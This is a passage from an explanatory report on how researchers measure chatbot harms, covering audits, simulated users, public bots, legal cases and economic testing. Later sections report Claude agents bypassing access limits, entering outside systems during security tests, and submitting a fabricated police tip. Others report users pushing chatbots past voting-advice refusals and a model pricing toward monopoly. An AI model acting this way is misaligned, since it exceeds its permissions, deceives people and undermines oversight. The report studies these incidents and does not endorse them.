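Most of these trials were too short to observe slow harms. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues lasted a single sitting, and the longer trials of flattery and loneliness lasted two to four weeks, whereas some of the deaths described in lawsuits followed months of use. Longer trials are possible. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises one in which access to a chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers over a full year.

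Volunteers may also differ from the people at greatest risk. Participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues used ChatGPT for 5.32 minutes a day on average, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users. Ethical precautions can also keep more serious situations out of a study. In the 2025 preprint of their flattery study, Cheng and colleagues say they chose fairly low-stakes conflicts to limit participants' distress.

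Models also change faster than researchers can publish. Fang and colleagues released their results on GPT-4o in March 2025, and by early August OpenAI had removed that model for most ChatGPT users. Findings about people, such as their tendency to leave out important symptoms, will probably stay relevant longer than findings about one model's mistakes.

Trials of this size are too small to study the most serious outcomes, because detecting even a doubling of a rare injury could take hundreds of thousands of participants. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. At that rate, only one or two of the 981 participants in Fang and colleagues' trial, who were split into nine groups, would be expected to show such signs in a given week.

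## What tests through APIs show

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. A test through an API needs no participants and does well on most of the six conditions for measurement. Researchers know the denominator because they choose the questions, and they decide which model gets which input. Replies arrive within seconds, and anyone with an account can run the test. Some subjects, such as voting rules, also have an agreed answer key. However, these tests don't measure outcomes, so they can show that a model gave the wrong registration deadline but not that anyone missed the real one as a result.

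### How an audit works

Researchers call a planned test of a deployed system an audit. An audit of chatbots' answers about voting might go as follows.

1. **Define the population of questions.** Ideally this would be every question that voters ask chatbots about how to vote. Only the companies have that list, so auditors write their own questions or collect them elsewhere.
2. **Draw a sample.** A random sample can stand for the whole population. A set of deliberately hard questions gives an error rate for hard questions only.
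3. **Fix the settings.** These include the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions to the model, and the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. Peart and colleagues, who tested how models respond to signs of distress, used no system prompt, switched off step-by-step reasoning and set the temperature to 0.7.
4. **Repeat each question.** The same question can get a good answer once and a bad one the next time. Peart and colleagues ran each of their conditions 100 times on three models and 30 times on three more expensive ones.
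5. **Score the answers against a key.** Somebody has to establish the right answers independently, a stage that de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, call "ground-truthing".
6. **Give an interval.** A different sample would have produced a somewhat different error rate, and the interval shows how different it could plausibly have been.

Suppose the auditors find 14 errors in 100 answers. A common choice is the Wilson interval, which works better than simpler formulas when errors are few:

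[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed error rate (0.14), n is the number of answers (100), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The formula gives a range of about 8.5% to 22%. Two chatbots with 10 and 18 errors in 100 answers could therefore be equally accurate.

The formula assumes that the 100 answers are independent. If the auditors asked 20 questions five times each, and the model always gave the same answer to the same question, they would have only 20 independent observations. If the model got three of the 20 questions wrong, the interval would run from about 5% to 36%. Similarly, Peart and colleagues report Wilson intervals based on 270 or about 900 conversations per model and condition, but all of these conversations come from nine scenarios. The intervals show how much the results might change if the same nine scenarios were run again, but give little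 idea of how the models would do on other scenarios.

The scoring rule can affect the measured failure rate more than the sample does. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 news questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. When the standard also covered bias and the choice of sources, 90% failed.

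### Voting information before the 2026 midterms

In October 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises a report by the US broadcaster NPR, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

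The results depended more on the chatbot than on the question. About one in three of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. If every chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four (Perplexity and three Google products) must have given wrong or outdated answers about 7% of the time on average.

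The overall figure therefore depends heavily on which chatbots the testers included, and would have been about 11% without Claude. It also doesn't measure the error rate that voters encountered, which depends on how many people use each chatbot and what they ask.

NPR tested whether five chatbots would recommend candidates to three fictional New York voters, one liberal, one independent and one conservative. All five chatbots declined at first. After two or three prompts, often including a remark that the user was "in a hurry", four of them gave the liberal and conservative voters lists of candidates to consider. An audit that stopped at the first reply would have missed these lists.

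OpenAI objected that an experiment designed to elicit a particular response does not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. The objection is fair if someone reads the result as a frequency, but a rule that users can get around by claiming to be in a hurry is still a problem. Anthropic provided some of the missing frequency data. In a sample from one week in September 2026, users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude. Outsiders can estimate how a chatbot responds to such a request, but they need the company's records to know how often users make it.

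### The API and the product

Anthropic also questioned the result for Claude, pointing out that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's answers through the API against those on the website and found them comparable.

With too few questions, that comparison can fail to detect a large difference. Suppose the researchers asked each version 100 questions and found error rates of 33% through the API and 22% on the website. The difference would not be statistically significant, even though the error rate was a third lower on the website.

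Companies have raised this objection. The Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024) reported that experts had rated half of several models' election answers inaccurate. A Meta spokesperson called Llama 2 "a model for developers" and not something the public would ask about elections, but the article noted that people could easily use it through chatbots such as Poe. A bare model is a poor substitute for its maker's own product in a test, but it may closely resemble another company's product that adds little to it.

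A product can give different answers from the model it runs on. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes supplementing ChatGPT before the midterms with information from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles voting rules with state and local officials. Testing the model alone would probably miss the effect of this information. A product may also perform worse than the model alone, for instance if a long history with one user weakens a safeguard.

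Some researchers avoid the problem by testing the product. States United's *AI and Elections* tested a free ChatGPT subscription, Google AI in a private browser session, and Google AI through an account with a history of browsing sites sceptical about elections. It collected 402 responses in early 2026, after a preliminary round of 497. Testing the product shows what a particular kind of user might see, but it is slower than testing through an API and gives researchers less control over the settings.

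Most companion apps don't offer an API. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, wrote a program that operated Replika through a web browser. Because companion apps often treat new accounts differently, each invented user exchanged ordinary details about childhood, work and hobbies before the program introduced risky subjects.

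### Changing one thing at a time

Paired tests are audits that compare a model's replies to two inputs that are identical except for one detail, so they need no answer key. They suit decisions such as hiring and lending, where it is often hard to say which applicant deserves to succeed, but an applicant's name should clearly make no difference.

Suppose an auditor sends a model 1,000 CVs and asks which applicants to shortlist. The auditor then sends the same CVs again with only the names changed, from names typical of group A to names typical of group B.

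| | Shortlisted with name B | Rejected with name B |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted with name A | 400 | 50 |
| Rejected with name A | 30 | 520 |

The model shortlists 45% of applicants under name A and 43% under name B. If these were two separate groups of 1,000 people, a gap of two percentage points would be well within the margin of error of about 4.4. But the 920 CVs that got the same decision twice reveal nothing about the effect of the name, so the auditor can set them aside. Of the 80 that got different decisions, 50 favoured name A and 30 favoured name B. If the name made no difference, random variation should split them about evenly. McNemar's test measures the imbalance:

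(50 − 30)² / (50 + 30) = 5.0

This is above 3.84, the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the same two-point gap is now detectable. An auditor could test lending the same way by changing the name on a loan application and comparing the interest rates the model proposes.

A paired test gives strong evidence that the name changed the model's output, but the reason may be unclear, since a name can suggest age, class or nationality as well as ethnicity. The test also doesn't show that anyone was denied a job. A recruiter might overrule the model, or might have been more biased without it.

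Peart and colleagues worked with three community mental health support workers to test whether models respond differently when a person reveals distress gradually. They wrote a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend and cooking with what is in the cupboard. Each of the nine scenarios added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse to this conversation, at low, medium or high severity. One mild sign of depression was "sorry slow, not sleeping well". The five signs appeared either together in the last message or one at a time, in every fifth message.

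Two of the support workers independently decided what response they would expect in each case, from gently suggesting help to putting the person's safety before the task. They agreed in 15 of 18 cases, and the researchers used the lower expectation in the other three. The models' responses depended on whether the signs appeared together or gradually, though this barely affected the workers' expectations.

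| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | Suggested some support, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

The results depend heavily on the standard used, as the last two columns show. GPT-5.5 suggested some kind of support in 71% of the conversations with scattered signs, but the suggestion was as strong as the support workers wanted in only 3%. Someone who thinks the workers' standard is too demanding would judge GPT-5.5 much less harshly, though the gap between the two conditions would remain.

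Part of that gap may come from the scoring, which covered only the reply at turn 21. A model that had urged the user to see a doctor at turn 11 might reasonably have returned to the recipe by then, and it would get no credit for the earlier advice. The user's messages were also scripted, so if a model asked how the user was coping, the next message was still about pasta. Peart and colleagues accepted this so that every model would receive identical messages.

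### Simulated users and automated judges

Using another model to simulate the user removes the second limitation, because the simulated user can respond to each reply. The largest recent example is ImpactBench, which Archiwaranguprok and colleagues built from 26 existing and newly submitted benchmarks. It has 460 measures of desirable behaviour, such as encouraging a user to think through a decision, and 349 of undesirable behaviour, such as excessive flattery. Each measure has three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version, so testing ten models produced 48,540 conversations.

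Claude Sonnet 5 played the user. It received a description of a person, a reason for seeking help and a hidden instruction to try to make the other model fail. GPT-5.6 Luna then judged whether the behaviour in question had occurred in each conversation.

The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for it, and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 53.1%. They differed much more on avoiding undesirable behaviour, where scores ranged from 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The models scored worst on learning. For example, when a simulated student pressed Claude Sonnet 5 for help with a psychology paper, it wrote the entire paper.

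ImpactBench accounts for repeated observations of the same measure when estimating uncertainty. The researchers repeatedly drew random sets of measures, keeping all the conversations for each measure together, and measured how much the scores varied. The 95% interval for avoiding undesirable behaviour runs from 50.4% to 55.6%. Treating the 20,940 conversations behind that score as independent would have given an interval about a quarter as wide, from about 52.4% to 53.8%.

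The judge is a larger source of doubt. A panel of outside experts checked some of its verdicts, which matched the panel's majority in 83.3% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.667 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This comparison seems to rest on only four measures, with nine conversations each. The experts also disagreed with one another, and on the most contested measure two experts gave the same verdict only 44.4% of the time.

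The judge was also not fully consistent. It graded the same 240 conversations three times and gave the same verdict each time for 82.5% of them. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was itself one of the ten models under test, so some of the conversations it graded were its own.

The judge's errors distort ImpactBench's overall failure rate less than they would a count of rare harms, because failure is common in its scenarios. Suppose the judge is wrong one time in six, equally often in both directions. The Rogan–Gladen correction would lower the overall failure rate on undesirable behaviour only slightly, from 46.9% to about 45%. But it would widen the gap between the best and worst models from 39 to 58 percentage points, since random errors pull every score towards 50%. The ranking could also be wrong if the judge scores its own replies more leniently.

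A consistent judge can still apply a bad criterion. All ten models failed every conversation on seven measures of whether a model intrudes on a user's planning. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues advise caution about these results until they have checked the scoring rules, because a score of zero for every model may be due more to the test than to how the models behaved.

The judge's method can also miss bias. ImpactBench has a few measures of whether models treat people differently because of their names, and models avoided the undesirable behaviour in 79.2% of those conversations. But the judge reads one conversation at a time. It might detect an insulting remark, but only a paired test could show that a model would have suggested a higher salary under another name.

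Juneja and Lomidze also used a model to play vulnerable people, such as someone with an eating disorder, in conversations with Replika. Automated classification labelled 15.2% of the app's 1,674 replies as harmful. The share was 62.5% in conversations about purging or similar behaviour and 56.2% in those about substance use after trauma. The researchers capped each scenario at 15 turns, so these two figures are probably based on a few dozen replies at most. Still, the results show that a product sold as a companion sometimes goes along with dangerous behaviour instead of discouraging it.

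These percentages don't estimate how often real users get such replies. ImpactBench's scenarios are stress tests, and reviewers judged that the simulated user applied significant or extreme pressure in 70.9% of the conversations they checked. In one, a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra to help choose between two jobs. The model offered a way to compare them, but the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer. The model then replied "Turn down this offer", which counted as a failure, although many people would say it gave the user what they asked for.

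### Whether simulated users behave like people

Unrealistic simulated users might make a model look better or worse than it is. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested this on a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer service for an airline and a shop. They had 451 people act as customers in 165 tasks, such as booking a flight, and then had 31 models act as customers in the same tasks. They scored how closely each model resembled the people on an index from 0 to 100. The index combined the customers' writing style, how they shared information, how they asked for clarification and reacted to mistakes, how often the agent succeeded with them, and how they rated the agent.

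Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7, while the best simulator scored 76.0. Simulators were too polite and too similar to one another, and they gave all the relevant details at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they changed course instead of complaining. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones. Models also rated the service too generously. GPT-5.1 overestimated, by 55% of the rating scale, how human-like people would find the agent. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people.

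*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. They were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so tests that rely on them may be least accurate for groups that developers already know less about.

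Both studies concern customer service, where the user has a set goal. People talking about a divorce or a delusion may be even harder to imitate. A simulator told to press for a bad answer will not be too cooperative in the way Zhou and colleagues describe, but it may be too persistent. In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, results from simulated patients only weakly predicted those from real participants.

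Experts rated 81.4% of the conversations sampled by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues somewhat or very realistic. This suggests that most of the conversations are plausible individually, but the set as a whole could still differ from real users' conversations, for example because nobody in it forgets to mention something, gets bored or stops replying after two messages.

These weaknesses matter less when researchers compare models than when they estimate how people will fare. If the same simulated user puts the same kind of pressure on ten models, a large difference in the results probably comes from the models. Even then, a model that handles polite, articulate users well may not be the best with confused ones.

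### New versions

An audit describes a system at one point in time. After the voting test, Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections, and Anthropic said it had recently updated Claude's default instructions on requests for voting advice. States United found that Google AI's output had changed, apparently more on elections than on other subjects. A researcher who sees only the product may not know whether a better result comes from a new model, new instructions or a new source of data.

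Auditors can partly deal with this by repeating the same questions on each version and counting which answers improved and which got worse, as in a paired test. They can often choose a specific version of a model through an API, which makes the comparison cleaner, but companies eventually withdraw old versions. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently than they would with ordinary users.

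Repeating an audit takes little work when the answer key stays the same. For voting questions, auditors have to recheck the key before each election, because registration deadlines can change and someone who relies on an old answer could register too late.

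## What can be learned from bots

Researchers can observe bots more easily than private chats. A bot on a social network posts where anyone can read it. A bot on an airline's website does one job for a named company that has written rules and can be sued. An agent that fills in forms on other people's websites leaves a log of its actions. Each of these features helps meet a different condition for measurement.

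| Condition | Bot that posts in public | Bot with one job | Agent on websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcome | Reactions, such as likes and replies | Often, such as a refund or booking | The action, but not always its effects |
| Agreed answers | Seldom | The operator's own rules | Its instructions, where they are clear |
| Known denominator | Yes, if the account is openly a bot | To the operator only | To whoever runs the agent |
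| Assignable exposure | Only by experimenting on the public | Yes, by the operator | Yes, in tests |
| Short delay | For reactions | Usually | Usually |
| Access for outsiders | Yes | To the answers, but not the records | Website owners see only their own site |

### Counting what a public bot posts

Bots that are openly bots are the easiest to study. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, replies in public when a user mentions it in a post. *Asking Grok* (2026) covers 169,137 of these requests and Grok's replies. Users wanted fact-checking or context in 54.4% of requests. Most requests (79.8%) came in the middle of a thread, and the median delay after the thread began was about five hours.

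The median reply appeared on users' screens only 44 times and got no likes, reposts or replies. But the median is a poor measure of total exposure, because a few replies may have been very widely read. If 999 replies had 44 views each and one had a million, that one reply would account for about 96% of all views, and the median would still be 44. To estimate harm, a researcher would need to know what the most-viewed replies contained.

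A reply may also get little attention simply because few people are reading the thread. *@GrokSet* (2026) therefore compares Grok's posts with users' posts in the same conversation, using the model

log(replies + 1) = β₀ + β₁ × Grok + u + ε

where Grok is 1 for the bot's posts and 0 for users' posts, u allows for how busy the conversation is, and ε is everything else. The estimate of β₁ is −0.470. Since e^(−0.470) is about 0.625, the researchers report that Grok's posts get 37.5% fewer direct replies. Strictly, the percentage applies to the number of replies plus one. For a post that would otherwise get one reply, it implies a fall to 0.25 replies, or 75%. It's also unclear what the fall means, since people may be ignoring Grok or may have nothing to add once it has answered.

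Some harms are visible in the posts themselves. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examines intimate images that Grok generated of people who had not consented. Publishing such an image harms the person in it even if no reader acts on it. Counting these posts therefore comes much closer to counting harms than counting bad medical answers would.

The researchers kept the earlier post and the user's request together with Grok's response, because the response alone is not always enough to identify a case. For example, a picture of a woman in a costume may be harmless if she asked for it but abusive if a stranger made it from her holiday photo.

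Research accounts collected the conversations by opening Grok's public page of replies at random times of day and saving the most recent ones. This can catch abusive images before anyone deletes them, but visiting at random times does not produce a random sample of replies. Suppose each visit returns the latest 20 replies, and Grok posts 1,000 replies in a quiet hour and 10,000 in a busy one. A reply from the busy hour is then a tenth as likely to be sampled as one from the quiet hour. If 1% of the quiet hour's replies and 3% of the busy hour's are abusive, the rate in the sample will average 2%, but the true rate is 310 in 11,000, or 2.8%. Researchers can correct for this if they know how Grok's output varies over the day.

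### The Zurich experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure whether bots changed people's minds, which counting posts can't show. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, which gives researchers a public record of the outcome. According to The Decoder, the researchers' AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 deltas, or about 7.7 per 100 comments.

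To tell whether AI is unusually persuasive, researchers would need to compare that figure with the success of human commenters in similar threads. Changing someone's mind also isn't a harm in itself, because some of the people persuaded may have ended up with better-founded opinions.

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes bots that posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. This deception is easy to object to, and it also makes the experiment's result harder to interpret, since readers may have been responding more to an invented life story than to the argument.

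The people who debated the bots had not agreed to take part. In Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), the community's moderators say its members "deserve a space free from this type of intrusion". They also say the experiment was unnecessary, because OpenAI had already studied persuasion with data from the same community without experimenting on people who had not consented.

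An archive of old debates is a reasonable substitute for some purposes. Researchers can use it to compare a model's arguments with those people made, but not to find out whether the original author would have awarded the model a delta. A study with consent could come closer. Volunteers could agree in advance that some replies might come from bots, and learn at the end which ones did. Knowing this could make them more suspicious, so the result might not match what happens when nobody expects a bot.

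Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university at first stood by its approval of the study, though the lead researcher received a warning. The university later promised to review how it assesses such projects, and the researchers decided not to publish. Reddit's top lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

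Because the researchers in the experiment had created all the accounts themselves, they knew how many Reddit failed to catch, which outside observers rarely know. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of 404 Media's report, says that Reddit's spam filters eventually blocked 21 of the 34 accounts. The other 13, or 38%, escaped the filters, so a study of only the blocked accounts would have missed them.

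### Influence campaigns

The same problem affects research on covert influence campaigns, in which people try to sway public opinion while hiding who they are. An AI company can detect some campaigns that a social network would miss, because it has the requests that produced the posts. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), for example, reports that OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts originating in Russia and used to promote the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

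But the requests don't show how many people read the resulting text. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators usually combine AI with websites and social media accounts, rarely use only one platform, and may use different companies' models at different stages. One company's records may therefore cover only part of a campaign, and researchers have to follow the text to other platforms to find its audience.

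The campaigns that companies detect may also be unlike those they miss. In a hypothetical set of 100 covert accounts, 80 are clumsy and average 50 views per post, while the other 20 are skilful and average 5,000. If moderators catch 72 of the clumsy accounts (90%) and 2 of the skilful ones (10%), the detected accounts average about 184 views per post, while all 100 average 1,040. Anyone who saw only the detected accounts would greatly underestimate the bots' reach. The bias could also go the other way, because widely read posts attract more scrutiny.

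Even an accurate count of views would not measure influence. Thousands of people can scroll past a false claim, or read it and not believe it. Testing whether the claim changed their opinions would be much easier for a social network than for an outside researcher.

### A wrong answer with a price

Bots that do one job for an organisation can provide much firmer evidence, because the organisation has written rules and a mistake may cost a specific sum. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is an unusually complete example.

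In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could claim the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same reply linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied for a refund within a week, but Air Canada refused. An employee later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

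The airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal disagreed and held the company responsible for all the information on its website. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

This case has almost all the evidence that a private chat about health or marriage lacks. Moffatt had a screenshot of the reply, the airline's own page gave the correct answer, and the ticket prices showed the loss. The decision lists the fares, charges and taxes in enough detail for anyone to check the tribunal's arithmetic, which contains two $10 errors. By those figures, Moffatt paid $1,640.36 and should have paid $969.48. The difference is $670.88, which is $20 more than the award.

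The counterfactual still required some judgment. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price, but it set damages at the difference between the full and reduced fares. That figure is right if he would otherwise have secured the reduced fare before flying. If he would have stayed at home, he would have saved the whole fare but missed the trip.

The case is weaker evidence about language models in particular, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and it may not have used a language model. A single ruling also can't show how many passengers received the same answer. Moffatt pursued the refund for over a year, and others may have given up.

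Air Canada could search its chat logs for the 90-day promise, match those chats to bookings, and count the passengers who later applied for a refund and didn't get one. Ordinary chatbot companies seldom have an equivalent record of what their users did next.

Researchers can also test government bots against official rules, as they did for voting information before the 2026 midterms. A city that ran a bot for small businesses could also check its record of fines to see whether businesses that got a wrong answer about permits were later fined for following it.

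The stakes can be high even when a bot's job is narrow. Tessa, the eating-disorder charity's chatbot, gave dieting advice that might have been ordinary elsewhere but was risky for the people it served.

### Agents and the records they leave

When an agent acts on a website, researchers don't have to guess whether a person followed its advice. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action that Claude models took on real systems. They exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

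Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. On 18 July 2026, the model came to a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip through the Philadelphia police's form. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the website contained no description of the killer.

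Anthropic's log and the police's tip records both contained the submission from the start. Anthropic did not find it until 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

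The tip was closer to a near miss than to a serious harm, since nobody investigated it. Its cause is much clearer than in most chatbot cases, because the tip would not have existed without the model. The incident was hard to find, though. A log records what an agent did, but someone still has to recognise that the action was a problem, and nothing in the tip's text showed the police that a program had written it.

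The order in which Anthropic searched its logs may explain part of the delay. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes a review that began in July with cybersecurity tests. Anthropic first looked for incidents as serious as the break-ins it had already reported, and only later for milder ones.

A search can also miss serious cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems without permission during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The fourth, from January 2026, was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic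 found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator.

The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the same four cases and no others that were as serious.

The same incidents can produce very different rates, depending on the denominator:

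| Transcripts counted | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First search, of security tests with possible internet access | 3 in 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Wider search, transcripts with signs of internet access | 4 in 9.2 million | 1 in 2.3 million |
| Wider search, all transcripts | 4 in 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

The last rate is low partly because most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model probably had no chance to enter a real system. The first rate is the most relevant to security tests, though it includes transcripts in which the model may have had no internet access. None of the three rates applies to the agents that Anthropic's customers run, which have different tasks and safeguards. This comparison can't be made for the actions disclosed in October because, as Rijo points out, Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts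 it reviewed or the share of runs affected.

### Applying the results to private conversation

Findings about bots often don't carry over to private chat, even if the same model runs both. Most people who tag Grok on X are responding to somebody else's post, in front of other users. They probably ask about suicidal thoughts or a failing marriage much less often there than in a private chat. The share of Grok's public replies that are harmful is therefore a poor estimate of the share in private chat.

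Findings about how people use a bot may apply more widely than its error rates do. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer even though the correct rule was one click away, and someone asking about medicine might do the same. But one passenger's case can't show how common this is, and people may check more carefully when their health is at risk. Refund questions also take only a message or two, so answering all of them correctly doesn't rule out that a model would reinforce a user's delusion over several hundred messages.

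## The argument for studying economic decisions

Jake Moffatt could prove what Air Canada's chatbot had cost him because the loss was the difference between two fares. In December 2023 a network of researchers who apply abstract mathematics to economics argued that AI safety needed more work on economic decisions in general. Their post, the CyberCat Institute's *AI Safety Meets Value Chain Integrity*, makes the case in three steps:

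1. Language models act through language, and it is "extremely difficult to make convincing predictions" about harms that language carries. Governments are therefore debating regulation with little evidence.
2. Restricted domains are easier to reason about. The institute's example is the behaviour of "API bots".
3. Economic decision-making is a "critically under-explored part" of AI safety, and researchers can build models of it and run simulations.

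The institute spends only a sentence or two arguing that language is hard to study and restricted domains are easier, but later evidence mostly supports both claims. Psychiatrists disagree about how a chatbot should reply to a suicidal user, while whether a customer meets an airline's refund rule has a definite answer. However, language may not be what separates the hard cases from the easy ones, because Air Canada's chatbot also caused harm through language.

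Software had set prices and traded shares for years before ChatGPT, and automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices. Companies also use AI to manage supply chains, where a missing five-dollar part can stop a car assembly line and cost millions of dollars an hour. The institute expected people to hand such decisions to language models even though, in 2023, almost nobody knew how well the models made them. It worried most that firms using the same AI supplier would make decisions that looked independent but weren't.

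### Building a market out of smaller games

The institute proposes a tool from game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each person's result depends on what others do. A game consists of the players, their choices, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of choices. A Nash equilibrium is a combination in which no player could get a higher payoff by changing only their own choice.

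These lists quickly become unmanageable. *Composing games into complex institutions* (Frey, Hedges and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Nepali farmers who share an irrigation system. If three farmers can each take a little water or a lot, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 outcomes, and a payoff for each farmer in each outcome makes 24 numbers. Adding a monitor who can either work or shirk raises this to 16 outcomes and 64 numbers.

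Compositional game theory builds large games from small, reusable pieces called open games. Each piece has inputs and outputs. In the irrigation example, a farmer's piece takes in a water level and passes on whatever water is left, so a modeller can connect three copies in a row. Information about payoffs travels the other way, because a farmer upstream may take less water if a penalty will follow. To add a monitor, the modeller connects another piece instead of rewriting the whole table. According to *Compositional game theory* (2016), which set out the mathematics, the hard part was defining the whole game's equilibria from those of its parts, because a combined game can behave in ways that none of its parts does alone.

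The CyberCat Institute's software, the Open Game Engine, originally checked whether a given set of strategies was an equilibrium and, if not, which better move a player had missed. The institute's *From Equilibrium Checking to Learning with the Open Game Engine* (2025) explains how its researchers adapted the software for players that learn. Each piece of a game now returns a payoff instead of a yes or no, and a separate program repeatedly adjusts the player's strategy to raise it. A researcher could also replace one seller in a market with a call to a language model's API and leave the rest unchanged, which would isolate the language model's effect.

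The method does not make a model of a market more accurate. Frey and colleagues call it a "representational advance" and say it offers no new equilibria. The CyberCat Institute likewise says its models are no more accurate than others, only about a hundred times faster and cheaper to build. If a modeller misjudges how buyers behave, the simulation will still be wrong.

The institute was also promoting its own product, which it called one of the "perfect tools" for the job. The engine had become a for-profit company, 20squares, earlier that year, and CyberCat Institute (2025) reports that the company provided the institute's initial funding. The network later tested the same technology with a major airline, to help it set fares that account for competitors' reactions. *The Untapped Potential of Game Theory in Revenue Management* (CyberCat Institute, 2025) lists "avoiding markets from spiraling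 down" among the possible benefits, though passengers might prefer the lower fares. This commercial interest is a reason to discount the praise for the software, but the argument for studying economic decisions doesn't depend on that praise. Other researchers have since tested language models in simulated economies with different software.

### Testing a model before it makes decisions

In 2026 the economists Chen, Hansen and Lu made a related argument in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*. They want evaluators to examine each model before anyone lets it make important decisions, whereas the CyberCat Institute wanted to simulate whole markets. The economists object that most tests involve one model, one user and one reply, so a model that passes could still be "harmless in a chat window and dangerous as a repeated price setter".

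A tendency to cooperate could explain both results. Users generally want a cooperative assistant, but two sellers that cooperate keep prices high. In a simulation that Chen and colleagues describe, GPT-4o gradually raised its price to the monopoly level, and at times above it, when prompted not to undermine profits.

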